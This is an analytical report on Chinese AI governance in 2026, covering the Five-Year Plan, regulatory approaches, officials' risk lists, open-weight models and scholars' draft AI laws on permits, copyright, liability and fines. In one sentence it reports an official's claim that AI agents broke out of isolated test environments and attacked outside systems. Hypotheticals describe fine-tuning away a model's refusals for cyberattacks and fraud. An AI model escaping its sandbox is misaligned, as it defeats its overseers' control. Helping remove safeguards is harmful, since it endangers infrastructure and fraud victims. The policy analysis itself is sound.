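"Healthy development" can include fast growth and emotionally engaging products. The planners want companies to develop "companionship-oriented" applications as a new form of consumption. A month after the plan appeared, five agencies issued the measures that restrict such applications. The two documents are compatible if a companion app counts as healthy until its users become dependent on it. The phrase "healthy development" would fit a law on subsidies, online content or dangerous models equally well, so the title of the legislative project indicates little about its contents.

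### What the planners offer AI developers

The plan's most concrete help for developers is with computing power and data. The government is to build national clusters of data centres, study the feasibility of very large ones, buy and lease computing services, and lower the cost of computing for smaller companies. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China attributes the plan's emphasis on efficiency to American export controls on advanced chips. Schaefer puts the rate of cloud use at about 28% in China and roughly 60% in the United States, and says China's is lower because state-owned companies and government agencies have long run their computing on their own premises. As a result, many small data centres compete for the same scarce chips.

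The planners want high-quality datasets in fields such as energy, health care and finance, and more text for training models. They also want a framework for the "responsible use" of training data, in Euclera's translation, or "reasonable use", in that of Paul Triolo of the Asia Society Policy Institute. The wording matters because the Chinese for reasonable use, 合理使用, is also the usual name for exceptions to copyright. Zhang Hongshi, the head of the Guangxi Academy of Social Sciences, uses the same term in a People's Daily essay, *加快构建安全可控的人工智能发展体系* (2026), but treats the framework as a way to control risk at its source. The planners have not said whether the framework would restrict what developers may copy or free them from having to obtain licences.

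Two reports to the March session add to the plan. In the annual Government Work Report, Premier Li Qiang promised faster adoption of AI agents and support for open-source communities. He also called for better AI governance, the first time the report had used such language, according to the newsletter analysis *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026). In its own report, the NDRC called for AI legislation and faster work on a framework to prevent and control AI safety risks. Both of He Rong's aims were already in the government's papers for the session when the minister spoke on 12 March.

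### Sandboxes and triggers

In its chapter on emerging industries, the plan promises to explore two ways of regulating new products, "sandbox regulation" and "trigger-based regulation".

In a regulatory sandbox, officials allow a limited trial of something that existing law forbids or does not provide for. They set conditions, such as where the trial may happen and how long it may last, and use the results to write permanent rules. Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, explains in the DigiChina forum that sandboxes suit products such as driverless cars, which cannot go on the road until the government changes the rules.

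Trigger-based regulation suits products that can reach the market without new rules. Companies release these products, and regulators step in quickly once a concrete risk appears.

Suppose a company has built an AI tutor. With a sandbox, the education authorities might let 20 schools use it for a term, with special permission to analyse pupils' records, and then decide on general rules. With trigger-based regulation, the company could sell the tutor to any school, and officials would act if, say, parents showed that it was giving children dangerous advice. The second approach gets the tutor to pupils sooner, but more of them are using it when the problem is discovered.

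The idea of waiting predates the current plan. Since 1 January 2020, national regulations on the business environment have required government departments to apply "inclusive and prudent" regulation to new technologies. In *数字经济视域下包容审慎监管的法治逻辑*, Liu Quan (2022) explains that this gives new businesses time to develop and room to make mistakes, while the government intervenes in proportion to the risk to the public. Liu concedes that this flexibility creates uncertainty, and recommends more open decisions, regulatory experiments and stronger supervision of the regulators.

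Companies bear much of that uncertainty. Angela Zhang writes that the state often holds back until a problem is highly visible and politically important, and that the sharp policy change that follows can frighten investors, as it did in China's earlier crackdown on technology companies. Regulators could reduce this danger by publishing a list of the events that would make them intervene, but the plan doesn't contain one.

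It is also unclear how far trigger-based regulation will apply to AI. The planners promise only to "explore" it for emerging industries in general. In the plan's chapter on AI governance, they instead want stronger algorithm registration and security assessment, and risk management throughout a system's life. Angela Zhang thinks regulators have taken a permissive approach to generative AI, but they required security assessments in 2023, when China's chatbots were only months old. AI companions are a better example of trigger-based regulation, since the rules came years after the products.

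### The dangers officials name

Officials became more specific about risks in the autumn. On 1 September Wang Lihong, a deputy head of the CAC's cybersecurity coordination bureau, described five groups of AI risks at a press conference. 界面's *中央网信办：当前人工智能领域主要面临5方面安全风险挑战* (2026) reports them in detail. On 13 September the Minister of State Security, Chen Yixin, published an article in a CAC magazine that names six risks. *中国国家安全部部长：人工智能发展带来六大风险挑战* (2026), from the financial website 金融界, lists them.

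Chen begins with political security, as one would expect from the white paper. The minister worries that hostile forces use deepfakes, generated text and automated accounts to spread political rumours cheaply and in bulk. Chen notes that by June China had more than 500 million users of AI products, and that they generated over 140 trillion tokens (small units of text) a day. These figures measure how widely AI is used, not how many rumours it produces. Wang also mentions illegal and harmful content, but only as one of several kinds of misuse.

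Prosecutors are concerned about fraud. Liu Taizong, head of the economic crime department at the Supreme People's Procuratorate, said in November that criminals were using deepfakes and language models in ways that threatened social stability. China Daily's *Legal system must keep pace with AI growth* (2026) reports that Liu also promised prosecutors' help in developing an AI law. At the March session, Zong Qiang, an NPC deputy from China Telecom, claimed that malicious code and live voice imitation were pushing the success rate of fraud close to 100%. That can hardly be true of fraud in general, since many people hang up on fraudulent callers. Two heads of cybersecurity companies gave similar warnings about AI-assisted attacks and, like Zong, recommended using AI for defence. The two executives' companies have an obvious interest in that market.

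Wang says AI is reducing demand for traditional labour. The planners want to monitor the effect, help companies keep staff and retrain workers. They also expect AI to create jobs, and they do not propose slowing its adoption to protect employment.

Most of Chen's list concerns national security. Chen cites two American models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, as signs that AI has made software flaws much easier to find and exploit. Chen also warns that foreign intelligence agencies use AI to collect data, that Chinese users enter sensitive information into foreign products, and that AI has moved from a supporting role in war to a central one.

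Chen and Wang both include foreign export controls among the risks of AI. On this view, falling behind is also a danger, so faster development can count as a security measure. This makes the minister's two aims easier to reconcile in theory, but it doesn't help anyone harmed by a Chinese model, and more Chinese chips would not make that model safer.

Officials have also begun to mention loss of human control in their speeches. In March the industry minister, Li Lecheng, "especially" emphasised that AI must remain under people's control, and Xi repeated the point in July. Wang said that during safety evaluations, agents built on advanced models had broken out of their isolated test environments and attacked real systems outside, and called for high vigilance against "extreme" loss of control. Chen's six risks do not include loss of control. The closest is open-source agents that outsiders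 can take over remotely, where the danger still comes from people. Wang and Chen published their lists within two weeks of each other, so the difference suggests that the departments had not yet agreed on which dangers matter most.

### Chen Yixin's risk control system

Chen's article proposes a system for preventing and controlling AI risks. According to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026), its main elements are:

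- a platform for supervising AI security, to monitor risks and give early warnings;
- stronger security reviews and closer coordination between departments;
- research on where AI is heading and on basic technologies, including chips and software;
- faster progress on specific laws and regulations for the research, development, application and oversight of AI.

Much of this was already policy. The Five-Year Plan calls for monitoring, early warning and emergency response, and the NDRC had promised in March to speed up work on a risk control framework. The platform is more concrete, though the China Daily report does not explain who would run it or whether companies would have to report incidents to it. If they did not have to, the platform's operators would mostly learn of problems after users or journalists had found them.

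The reference to research and development could matter more because a law of the kind Chen wants, unlike the 2023 measures on generative AI, could require tests in the laboratory. However, Chen asks for "specific" laws, which could mean several separate ones.

Chen is also an unusual advocate for AI safety rules because he heads China's main civilian intelligence agency. His position gives the proposal weight within the government, but it also means the system would likely pay more attention to spies and political content than to problems such as unreliable medical advice. Caixin's *国安部长陈一新撰文谈人工智能治理* (2026) reprints the opening of the article, in which Chen says a high level of security should drive the "healthy and orderly development" of AI. Officials in Chongqing use the same words to introduce targets for industrial output.

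### Standards for the whole life of an AI system

The NDRC's Wang Ruomeng gave no details of the life-cycle safety standards promised on 3 November, at least in the remarks that 覃建行 reported.

Zhang Hongshi's essay, published four weeks later, gives an idea of what the government's standards could involve. Zhang wants connected safety requirements for developing, testing, deploying, running and retiring a model. Developers would control the quality of training data and attack their own models to find weaknesses. High-risk systems would keep records that inspectors can check, and a person would be ready to take over. Zhang also wants officials to decide which high-risk applications may enter the market and to apply lighter rules to low-risk ones. This principle of moving the checkpoint upstream (关口前移) is nearly the opposite of waiting for a trigger. But Zhang leads a provincial research academy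 and does not speak for the NDRC, so the government's standards may well be less demanding.

Standards can turn a vague duty into a test that a company passes or fails. For example, a law might require "adequate" testing, while a standard specifies which attacks a model has to withstand. However, many Chinese standards are voluntary unless a law or regulation makes them binding, and the NDRC did not indicate whether the standards it planned would be binding.

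The number of standards is a poor measure of progress on safety. Vice Minister Xin Guobin of the industry ministry said in August that China had drawn up nearly 200 key AI standards (闫, 2026, *China has formulated nearly 200 key standards for AI sector*). Standards also help products work together, and the total does not show how many concern safety.

### A dangerous model that nobody can recall

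The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters, or weights, so that anyone can download, run and modify it. Many Chinese companies release their models this way, and the government encourages them to. The minister's two aims, fostering innovation and guarding against risks, are hardest to reconcile for these models.

Suppose a company tests a powerful new model, finds that it refuses to write malicious software, and publishes the weights. Two months later, after people in dozens of countries have copied the weights, researchers discover that a little extra training removes the refusals and that the altered model is very good at breaking into waterworks control systems.

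At this point the risk is concrete, so a trigger-based regulator acts. It orders the company to withdraw the model, tells Chinese websites to delete the files and warns the waterworks. If the company had offered only a chatbot, it could have corrected the model on its own servers, and every user would have had the safer version the next day. But the company cannot change the copies on other people's computers, so even a quick response from the regulator comes too late to remove the danger.

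The warning is still useful because the waterworks can repair their software. If the model instead helped someone make a dangerous virus, there might be no comparable repair. Wang Lihong mentions that AI makes it easier to enter high-risk areas of biology and genetics, but treats this mainly as a problem of research ethics.

China's existing rules might not require a pre-release assessment of an open-weight model capable of cyberattacks. The 2023 measures apply to services offered to the public, and publishing model weights may not count as offering a service. The measures also require assessments based on a service's capacity to influence public opinion, which has little to do with a model's ability to attack computers. Even lifecycle standards would leave a gap, because a developer cannot retire a model that thousands of other people are running.

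In March 2026 Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy published *非国家行为体滥用人工智能及其对国际安全的影响*, a collection of papers on how terrorists and criminal groups could misuse advanced AI and how to prevent this without holding back innovation. Weng Chunlu (2025), a doctoral student at the Central Party School, argues in *从二阶防控到四阶规避* that AI could cause a disaster like Chernobyl. Weng wants safety thresholds, worst-case planning and backup protections in place beforehand, partly because it is hard to establish responsibility after an AI accident.

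Defenders of a more patient approach can reply that regulators do not know in advance which ability to test for. The 2026 essay in 二十一世紀 warns that laws built around lists of risks can stop matching what the technology can do, and Yao Xu's point in the Fudan University interview, that effects take time to show, also applies here. In the example, the company tested its model and missed the danger, but it could have tried the extra training itself before publishing. Requiring companies to do so would catch this danger, though not every one.

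A more promising reply starts from Liu Quan's principle that intervention should depend on the size of the risk. Regulators could treat a worrying test result as the trigger, without waiting for an attack on a waterworks, and hold back the model's weights until the developer has dealt with the problem. I think this is the best version of trigger-based regulation, but it is not very different from regulation in advance, because somebody has to test every sufficiently powerful model before its release.

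Developers could also release such models in stages. Xu Lei (2026), in *实验主义治理*, recommends governing AI through trial and revision, partly through exemptions from liability. A company might first offer the model through its own servers, where it can watch for misuse and withdraw access, then publish the weights some months later. This would work much like a sandbox. The exemption would need limits, because a company that is never liable for a dangerous release has less reason to look for the danger.

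A Chinese rule on releases would affect many of the models people download because Chinese models, by Premier Li's account, lead the global open-source ecosystem. The objection that holding back one model achieves little if a competitor publishes another is therefore weaker for China than for most countries. The drawbacks would be correspondingly large, since universities and small companies would wait longer for good free models, and some of China's influence over the field could go to developers elsewhere.

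Trigger-based regulation is therefore reasonable for the AI tutor, whose maker can correct it before many children are harmed. But the few open-weight models powerful enough to help with serious attacks have to be checked before they are published.

### How seriously to take the safety language

*AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* treats the language as substantive. The previous plan mentioned AI safety technology only briefly, while the new one discusses safety in several places and in some detail. The paper also finds that the passage on lifecycle risk management closely follows what Xi told the Politburo, the Party's top leadership body, in April 2025. It accepts that the plan names few dangers but considers general language sensible in a document that has to last five years. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state think tank, makes the case for industry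 in *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), arguing that AI can grow sustainably only if a "safety core" sits inside the "flywheel" of development.

There is also good evidence that safety comes second. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics notes in the DigiChina forum that the plan repeatedly calls for the government to "accelerate" AI, and that China supports open-source models despite the safety risks. The plan's table of 20 main indicators includes growth in research spending and the digital economy's share of output. Its two security indicators cover grain and energy, and none of the 20 measures AI safety. The Star's *China's five-year plan emphasises 'orderly' AI development amid global tech volatility* (2026) describes a target to bring AI into 90% of the economy by 2030. Chongqing has a narrower target of 90% adoption for devices and agents. Officials can measure either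 target more easily than "safe and controllable", and they are likely to work hardest on the goals their superiors can check.

The missing indicator is not conclusive, since nobody has a good single measure of AI safety, and the targets for research and the digital economy are non-binding forecasts. The government's actions so far are better evidence. It requires assessments of political content before launch and imposes heavy fines, even where this delays chatbots and makes them less useful. It has so far addressed dangerous capabilities and loss of control with speeches, plans and a promise of standards. The first reading therefore fits content control well, while the second fits the risks that most worry many AI researchers.

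The new standards could change that, particularly if they cover open weights. The plan includes a promise to strengthen the open-source ecosystem, with no safety conditions. A binding standard on when developers must withhold a model's weights would show that the government was willing to give up some development for safety.

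## What legal scholars' draft AI laws would require

By early December 2026 the government had not published a draft AI law. Law professors have published complete drafts, which don't bind the officials who will write the actual law but are the most detailed evidence of what it might contain.

The best-known draft is a "model law" that a team at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS), a state research institution, released in August 2023. A group centered on China University of Political Science and Law released its own draft in March 2024, and Zhejiang University published a proposal in September 2026.

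### The authors and their access to government

Zhou Hui, who complained of "nine dragons managing the water", led the drafting of the model law as part of a CASS research project on AI ethics and regulation. The team offered it as a reference for legislative work and expected to revise it, according to DigiChina's *Analyzing an Expert Proposal for China's Artificial Intelligence Law* (2023). Version 2.0 came out before Yang Jianjun, Zhang Linghan and colleagues published their 2024 essays. CASS scholars disagree on the subject. Zhi Zhenfeng, who also works there, would leave a unified law for later.

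Seven people wrote the 2024 draft, and six of them also contributed to those essays. Six of the seven are university academics. The other, Cheng Ying, works at a research institute under the industry ministry, which makes Cheng the author closest to a regulator. Zhang, Yang and colleagues published the draft, *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People’s Republic of China* (2024), on a university's social media account rather than through an official channel.

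The Zhejiang team had more contact with companies, visiting more than 20 AI firms in Hangzhou and some leading internet companies. It also exchanged views with ministries and worked in parallel on two draft regulations for the city. It cut its text from 174 articles to 99 in about six months, according to 陈卿媛's (2026) Red Star News article *浙大版人工智能法专家建议稿发布*. Scholars interviewed for Caixin's *浙大版人工智能法建议稿出炉* (易天一 and 单玉晓, 2026) thought the draft responded to companies' complaints about duplicated compliance work, too many procedures before launch and heavy burdens on small firms.

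Such access does not guarantee influence. In the early 2000s a government office asked a CASS team under Zhou Hanhua to work on personal data, and the team produced a draft law in 2005. The effort stalled for years, and by the time officials resumed it in the late 2010s, technology and law had changed so much that DigiChina finds little of the 2005 text in the Personal Information Protection Law of 2021. The 2023 model law could go out of date faster. It predates the wide use of AI agents, and three years later there is still no official text for it to influence.

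### Who and what the drafts cover

The model law and the 2024 draft have almost the same territorial scope. Both apply to developing, providing and using AI in mainland China, and to activities elsewhere that may affect China's national security, public interests or the rights of people and organisations there. If Chinese companies download a foreign developer's model, that developer could therefore fall under either text. The model law would also require the developer to appoint a representative in China.

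DigiChina's *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (2023), a translation with the Chinese original, defines AI as automated systems that have some autonomy, serve particular goals and can influence a physical or virtual environment through prediction, recommendation or decision-making. The definition includes models as well as finished services. A "provider" is anyone who offers AI to the public, for profit or not. A company that publishes a model's weights would probably count as a provider, though its status is less clear under the generative AI measures now in force.

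Like Shanghai's, the definition is wide enough to include a route planner, and the model law attaches duties to everything it defines as AI.

The 2024 draft lists more rights for people affected by AI. Anyone whose interests an AI system may significantly affect could ask for an explanation, reject a decision made by AI alone, and have it made again with a human involved. Employers could not dismiss or punish workers solely on the basis of AI, and courts and government bodies could use AI output only as a reference. These articles would probably matter more to a job applicant rejected by a screening program than the draft's requirements for large models.

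### The model law's negative list

The model law would create a negative list for AI. In Chinese economic policy, a negative list names the activities that are restricted and leaves the rest open. A company would need a government permit before developing or providing anything on the list. For everything else, it would only have to file details with the regulator within ten working days of launch.

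A permit applicant must be a legal person established in China, with a Chinese citizen in charge. It must have specialist staff, systems for quality control and ethics review, an emergency plan and enough money. The regulator has ten working days for a preliminary check and 45 days for the full review, which it can extend by ten. If a technical improvement or a new group of users changes the risk, the company has to apply again.

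The drafters left the regulator to decide which AI belongs on the list, based on how important a product is to the economy and society and how much harm would follow if someone attacked, altered, destroyed, stole or illegally used it. This test deals well with hackers and criminals. It does not mention a system that does damage on its own while working for its lawful owner, although other articles require human supervision and the ability to take over.

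Jason Zhou of Concordia AI, which organised the translation, called the draft flexible and pragmatic in DigiChina's forum, but found it unclear how the regulator would draw up the list and how permits would relate to ethics reviews. Whether the law struck the right balance would depend on what was on the list. The drafters defend the mechanism as a balance between safety and development, with safety as the bottom line. That explains why they wanted a list but does not answer Jason Zhou's objection. Zhou Hui later gave a better answer, that a law should state a principle where lawmakers cannot yet settle the details. Under the model law, the regulator must also publish the list at least six months before the law takes effect, which gives companies some warning.

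The requirements for research permits are harder to defend on practical grounds. An application must include a security assessment report and a summary of the logs from the applicant's safety measures, even though the model a company is asking to train does not exist yet. The drafters presumably meant an assessment of the plan or of an earlier model, but a regulator who read the article literally could never approve a first project.

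Developers of foundation models, general-purpose models on which others build products, have extra duties whether or not they are on the list. They must manage security risks, write rules for using the model and stop serving companies that seriously break the law. They must also publish a yearly report on social responsibility and set up an independent body, made up mainly of outsiders, to supervise development. Jason Zhou took these duties as a sign that Chinese experts shared some of the international concern about the most advanced models.

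The filing rule would affect far more companies than the permits. Today a provider has to file its algorithm only if the service can influence or mobilise the public. Under the model law, every AI provider outside the negative list would have to file, including the maker of a route planner, and audit its products at least every two years. Filing and auditing could well be the law's most burdensome requirements for small companies.

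### Critical AI in the 2024 draft

Zhang Linghan's group wrote the categories into the law and dropped the general permit. "Critical AI" would include:

- AI used in critical information infrastructure, such as power or payment networks;
- AI with a significant effect on people's life, freedom or dignity;
- foundation models that reach a certain level of computing power, parameters and scale of use;
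- other cases specified in laws and administrative regulations.

A provider would have to register within seven working days after the authorities notified it that its system was critical. It would also have to appoint a person responsible for AI protection, prepare an emergency plan and have the system assessed at least once a year. Officials could carry out random tests and organise drills. Providers would need a licence only where another law or administrative regulation required one.

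All other developers and providers would have to assess their products before offering them, checking for discrimination, effects on the public and whether any required ethics review had taken place. They could do this themselves or hire someone, and would have to keep the report for three years. Small companies would avoid the model law's universal filing requirement, but officials would know less about what was on the market than under that law.

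The category for foundation models depends partly on "scale of use", which a new model acquires only after release. If the authorities required a model to meet all three criteria, even the most powerful model in the country would not count as critical on the day it came out. The problem is worst for open-weight models, since nobody can count the users of copies that run on private computers. The drafters could fix the problem by replacing "and" with "or", so that computing power alone would be enough.

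### Zhejiang's test of fit

Sun Xiaoxia, who heads Zhejiang University's institute for digital rule of law, objects to judging AI by its power alone. Sun told 陈卿媛 that risk comes from a mismatch between what a system can carry out (能), how reliable its judgement is (智) and what people ask it to do (事). The June 2026 essay in 二十一世紀 that criticised laws built around lists of risks argued for the same principle.

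The Zhejiang draft grades capability, "cognitive maturity" and the impact of tasks. Capability has four levels, from assisting a person to acting autonomously. Cognitive maturity also has four, and depends on factors such as accuracy, calibrated confidence, recognition of abnormal inputs and the conditions for a human to take over. Tasks have a low, general or high impact. The draft presumes that a task is high-impact if it involves areas such as health, liberty, education, employment, policing or public safety. It bans some applications whatever their grade.

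Sun gives the example of a program that reads medical scans. It can go through a huge number of images quickly, but its reasoning about rare and difficult illnesses is limited. A hospital could use it to sort routine scans and leave the hard cases to doctors. If the program performed badly even on routine scans, Sun would move it to simpler work before considering scrapping it.

This assessment is more precise than a list of products, because the same program can be safe in one ward and dangerous in another. It also takes more work, because four levels of capability, four of maturity and three of impact give 48 combinations, and somebody has to decide which are acceptable. The assessment applies to a particular version, use and environment, so a company that updates its model every month might have to repeat it each time. This may disappoint companies that hoped for fewer procedures, unless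 regulators accept a quick check for minor updates.

Sun concedes that the team has not yet worked out how to test cognitive maturity or how large a gap counts as a mismatch. The whole system depends on both. The team has promised further versions.

Deliberate misuse is a more basic difficulty. A program that finds and exploits software flaws quickly and reliably suits a criminal's task very well. It is dangerous because it is so capable, contrary to Sun's claim that AI's risks do not come from its strength. A ban on using AI for crime would apply to criminals but would not keep them from obtaining the program. The principle works best for accidents in which an honest user trusts a system too much, and a law that adopted it would still need some control over dangerous capabilities.

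| | Model law 1.0 | 2024 draft | Zhejiang draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main targets of stricter control | Items on a negative list; foundation models | "Critical AI", including large foundation models | High-impact tasks; banned applications |
| Main check | Permit before development or release if listed; otherwise filing after launch | Risk assessment before release | Assessment of fit for a version, use and environment |
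| Later checks | Audit at least every two years; new permit if the risk changes | Yearly assessment of critical AI; new assessment after any major change | New assessment when the system or task changes |

### A new agency or the existing ones

The model law would put a National AI Office in charge of developing and managing AI. The office would draw up the negative list, issue permits, organise standards, monitor risks and impose most of the fines. Other departments would cooperate within their own responsibilities. This is the obvious remedy for Zhou Hui's "nine dragons" problem of authority divided among many regulators, but it would take power from the CAC and several ministries, all of which would have a say in a government bill. It would also make one office responsible for both promoting and restraining the industry.

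Under the 2024 draft, the ministries keep their powers, and each supervises AI in its own field. A national coordination mechanism above them sets strategy and common rules, and an expert committee advises them. A company with a medical chatbot might still have to deal with both the health authorities and the CAC, although shared standards should reduce the repetition. This arrangement is somewhat less clear, but it gives the draft a better chance of getting through the State Council.

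### Copyrighted training data

China's Copyright Law has no article on AI training, as the lawyer Zeng Lin explains in the prosecutors' newspaper 检察日报 (*破解AI治理难题，立法该如何发力？*, 2026). The first version of the model law would require developers to respect intellectual property and encourage the state to explore rules suited to AI, but it would not fill this gap.

Article 24 of the 2024 draft would settle much of the question in developers' favour. A developer could train on copyrighted data without permission or payment if three conditions were met:

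- the use differs from the data's original purpose or function;
- it does not affect the normal use of the data;
- it does not unreasonably harm the owner's legitimate interests.

The developer would also have to mark the source of the data conspicuously. A novel would probably meet the condition about purpose because its author wrote it for readers, but exam questions that a publisher sells specifically for training models would not.

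The condition about harm is the most open to argument. A model that writes passable detective stories for free may reduce crime writers' sales without copying a line of their work, and the article does not specify whether that harm is "unreasonable". The duty to mark sources would help authors either way, because it is currently hard to prove that a developer used a particular book. But a model may learn from millions of works, and the article leaves unclear whether one long list on a website would be enough.

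Rights holders want the opposite default. In May 2026, 22 publishing and media organisations called for developers to obtain authorisation before using works, according to the Workers' Daily article *给AI训练“喂语料”，版权账怎么算？* (时斓娜, 2026). Zhang Hongbo, who runs the association that manages writers' copyright, wants commercial developers to obtain licences in advance and pay reasonably for them. He answers the objection that nobody can negotiate with millions of authors by saying that collective management organisations could sell blanket licences. That answer is convincing for books by members of such organisations, but less so for the forum posts and web pages that also go into training data.

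Liu Xiaochun, of the University of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, warns that checking rights at the training stage would raise costs for small companies. Liu would amend the Copyright Law or its implementing regulations so that copying purely for training is not an infringement, and would act first against models that reproduce protected works in their output. Cheng Ying, one of the drafters, held up Japan's exception as an example. Like Article 24, that exception does not settle which harm to the copyright holder is unreasonable.

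The Zhejiang team also considered whether an AI operator may train a model on an illustrator's work without permission, the question 易天一 and 单玉晓 use to introduce its draft.

### Liability and open source

Under Article 66 of the model law, a developer or provider that has failed in its legal duties must compensate people its AI harms, unless it can prove that it was not at fault. This reverses the usual burden of proof. An injured person rarely has access to a company's test records, which the company can easily produce. A company that tested properly and kept the records has a good defence.

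The article resembles the rule on damages in the Personal Information Protection Law, which also presumes fault. Because the legislature has already accepted that idea, the article is one of the more plausible provisions for a real statute. However, the drafting needs work because the opening sentence covers harm to the rights of individuals, while the next paragraph also mentions the losses of organisations, so a company that lost money could not be sure it had a claim.

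The 2024 draft specifies situations in which developers, providers or users are liable for the misuse of AI, according to the introduction to the English translation of Zhang and colleagues' text. It also encourages companies to insure themselves against claims by third parties. The insurer could inspect a company's safety measures and recommend improvements, then raise the premium or cancel the policy if the company neglected its duties. This could be useful where regulators are short of staff, if insurers can estimate the risk, but they have little past experience to go on for rare disasters.

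Sun also wants how well a system suits its task to guide legal liability. A hospital that used a program rated only for routine scans to make difficult diagnoses would presumably bear more of the loss than the program's maker. But Sun says that how the assessment would relate to existing negligence rules still has to be settled.

Developers who give their models away pose a special problem because they earn nothing directly from users and cannot supervise them. The model law's first version encourages open-source communities but does not exempt them from its duties. Version 2.0 reduced liability for open-source developers and added a provision on the reasonable use of training data. The 2024 draft encourages open-source projects to divide responsibility among themselves by agreement, usually in the licence that comes with the files.

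Hangzhou's draft AI regulation, apparently one of the two that the Zhejiang team was studying, is more generous to open source and gives it a separate chapter. 黄家欢 (2026) reports in *首次将“开源开放”设为独立章节* that the draft would introduce liability exemptions for open-source data and a graded safety assessment for open-source projects. The Supreme People's Court has also told judges that they may excuse developers of free open-source code modules under certain conditions, as 安然然 (2026) reported in Yicai's *最高法明确涉AI知产纠纷案件审理规则*.

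Others want to hold developers more accountable. Pan Jingui, a law professor at Southwest University of Political Science and Law, told 检察日报 that AI developers cannot claim to supply a neutral tool, because they choose the training data, design the model and filter its output. His argument is persuasive for a chatbot. A developer that has published its model's weights no longer controls how output is filtered, but it did choose the training data and decide to publish.

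### The fines

Under the model law, a company that broke a rule and refused to correct the fault could in most cases be fined up to 1 million yuan. In serious cases, the maximum would be 50 million yuan or 4% of the previous year's revenue. The maximum for developing or providing a listed product without a permit would be 4% of revenue, or 200 million yuan for a company with revenue of 5 billion. Managers could also be fined up to 1 million yuan. Ministries can now fine a company up to 200,000 yuan for a companion app that harms someone.

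Some of the articles on fines refer to the wrong provisions. The fine for having no permit cites Article 32, which lets the public ask the regulator questions, instead of Article 24, which contains the permit requirement. The general fine applies to breaches of Articles 34 to 51. This range includes Article 51, which lists the regulator's duties rather than companies' duties, and omits Article 33, which requires safety testing before release. The drafters probably added or removed an article late and did not update the references. As written, a company could skip the Article 33 testing without facing the general fine, although a separate article on security assessments would cover part of the gap.

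The fines are also ranked strangely. A provider that has not filed and refuses to do so could pay up to 1 million yuan, but one that obtains its filing with false documents would pay at most 100,000 yuan and lose the filing. The 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms have the same 100,000 yuan limit, so the drafters may have copied it from there.

The model law allows exceptions to these fines. The regulator would publish a list of minor breaches that it does not punish, and a company that fixed its compliance system could avoid punishment or even prosecution. According to AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China (Scholars' Draft)* (2024), the 2024 draft also imposes penalties but would let officials reduce liability for companies in supervised pilot schemes.

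### One open model under the three drafts

Suppose a company in Hangzhou trains a large general-purpose language model on text that includes thousands of copyrighted novels, without asking anyone's permission, and publishes the weights for free. Someone downloads them, trains away the model's refusals and uses it to write to elderly people, posing as their grandchildren. One victim loses 300,000 yuan and sues the company because the police cannot find the fraudster. A novelist whose books were in the training data also sues the company.

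Under the first version of the model law, the company would have to find out before training whether such models were on the negative list. They could well be, because the criteria include harm from illegal use. If they were listed, the company would need a permit both to develop the model and to publish it. If not, it would have to file within ten working days of publication. Either way, it would have the extra duties of a foundation model developer. One of these is to stop serving companies that seriously break the law, which would have little effect once the weights were public.

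The novelist would gain almost nothing from the model law. The case would depend on the Copyright Law, just as it does today.

The victim would be in a stronger position. The company had to identify risks and take reasonable measures against them, and fraud is an obvious risk for a model that writes convincing messages. If the company never checked how easily someone could remove the model's refusals, a court might find that it had failed in this duty, and the company would then have to prove it was not at fault. If it had run that check, found the refusals hard to remove and kept the results, the victim would probably lose.

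Under the 2024 draft, the company would need no general AI permit but would have to carry out a risk assessment before publication. The additional duties for critical AI would apply only once the authorities had notified it. The novelist would probably lose, unless the model reproduced long passages or the court accepted that cheap imitations caused unreasonable harm. The company would still have to include a conspicuous note of its sources. The draft does not make clear whether a company that left out the note would lose the exception, which could entitle the novelist to compensation, or would merely have to add the note later.

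The company's licence might state that users bear all responsibility for what they do with the model. That could protect the company against the fraudster, who accepted the licence by using the files, but it could not take away the rights of the victim, who never agreed to it. The victim would have to show that the case was one in which the draft makes a developer liable. If the company had bought third-party insurance, there would be money to pay a successful claim.

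The Zhejiang draft is harder to apply, because a general-purpose model has no single task. The company might have assessed the model for translation and office work and found a good fit. The fraudster changed both the version and the use, so that assessment no longer applied. This favours the company but does not settle the case, since a careful developer would expect some people to alter a free model. The novelist's claim would depend on the draft's answer to the question about the illustrator.

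Zeng Lin suggests three questions for deciding who is responsible when AI infringes someone's rights: who controls the technology, who profits from it and who could foresee the infringement. In this case, the company had no control after publication and earned nothing from the fraud, but it could have foreseen it. The Zhejiang assessment might help a judge evaluate foresight, especially if it showed that the company knew how easily the refusals could be removed. The judge would still have to decide how much weight to give foresight when the developer has no control and makes no profit, and therefore who owes the victim 300,000 yuan.

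## How courts decide AI cases without an AI law

If the victim of that fraud sued today, the judge would have to apply existing law, since none of the scholars' drafts has been enacted. Chinese judges handle an AI dispute much like any other. They identify the right or contract at stake, take the rule from the statute that covers it, and consider how the use of AI affects each condition in the rule. Most cases come under the Civil Code, which covers contracts, compensation for harm, and personality rights (a person's rights in their name, likeness, reputation and privacy). The Copyright Law, the Personal Information Protection Law and the Labour Contract Law cover much of the rest.

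Since 7 September 2026, judges have also had guidance from the Supreme People's Court's *关于依法审理涉人工智能纠纷案件的意见* (2026), whose 24 articles are the court's first set of rules on AI disputes. In the introduction, the court acknowledges that China has no dedicated AI law and says it made full use of existing statutes instead.

### What force the guidelines have

The Supreme People's Court can issue formal judicial interpretations, which judges cite in their judgments much as they do statutes. The court's AI guidelines rank lower. Zhao's *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes* explains that the court issued them as a policy document, so they create no new law and only guide judges in applying existing law. A judge who awards damages for a cloned voice still has to base the award on the Civil Code, and the company that made the clone can argue that the guidelines misread the Code. Few judges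 are likely to ignore the guidelines, though, because a higher court that follows them could overturn the judgment.

A law would be much stronger than the court's guidelines, which cannot create a fine, a permit or a new ground of liability. The legislature could also reverse any of the 24 articles by passing a law.

Individual rulings carry even less weight, because Chinese courts generally do not have to follow one another's decisions. The Supreme People's Court selects a few as "guiding cases", which lower courts are supposed to take into account, and publishes many more as examples. Its president, Zhang Jun, likes to convey policy through such examples because formal documents take longer to write, according to Supreme People's Court Monitor's *2025 Year-End Supreme People’s Court Typical Cases*. The court issued or helped to issue nearly two dozen groups of examples in the last two months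 of 2025.

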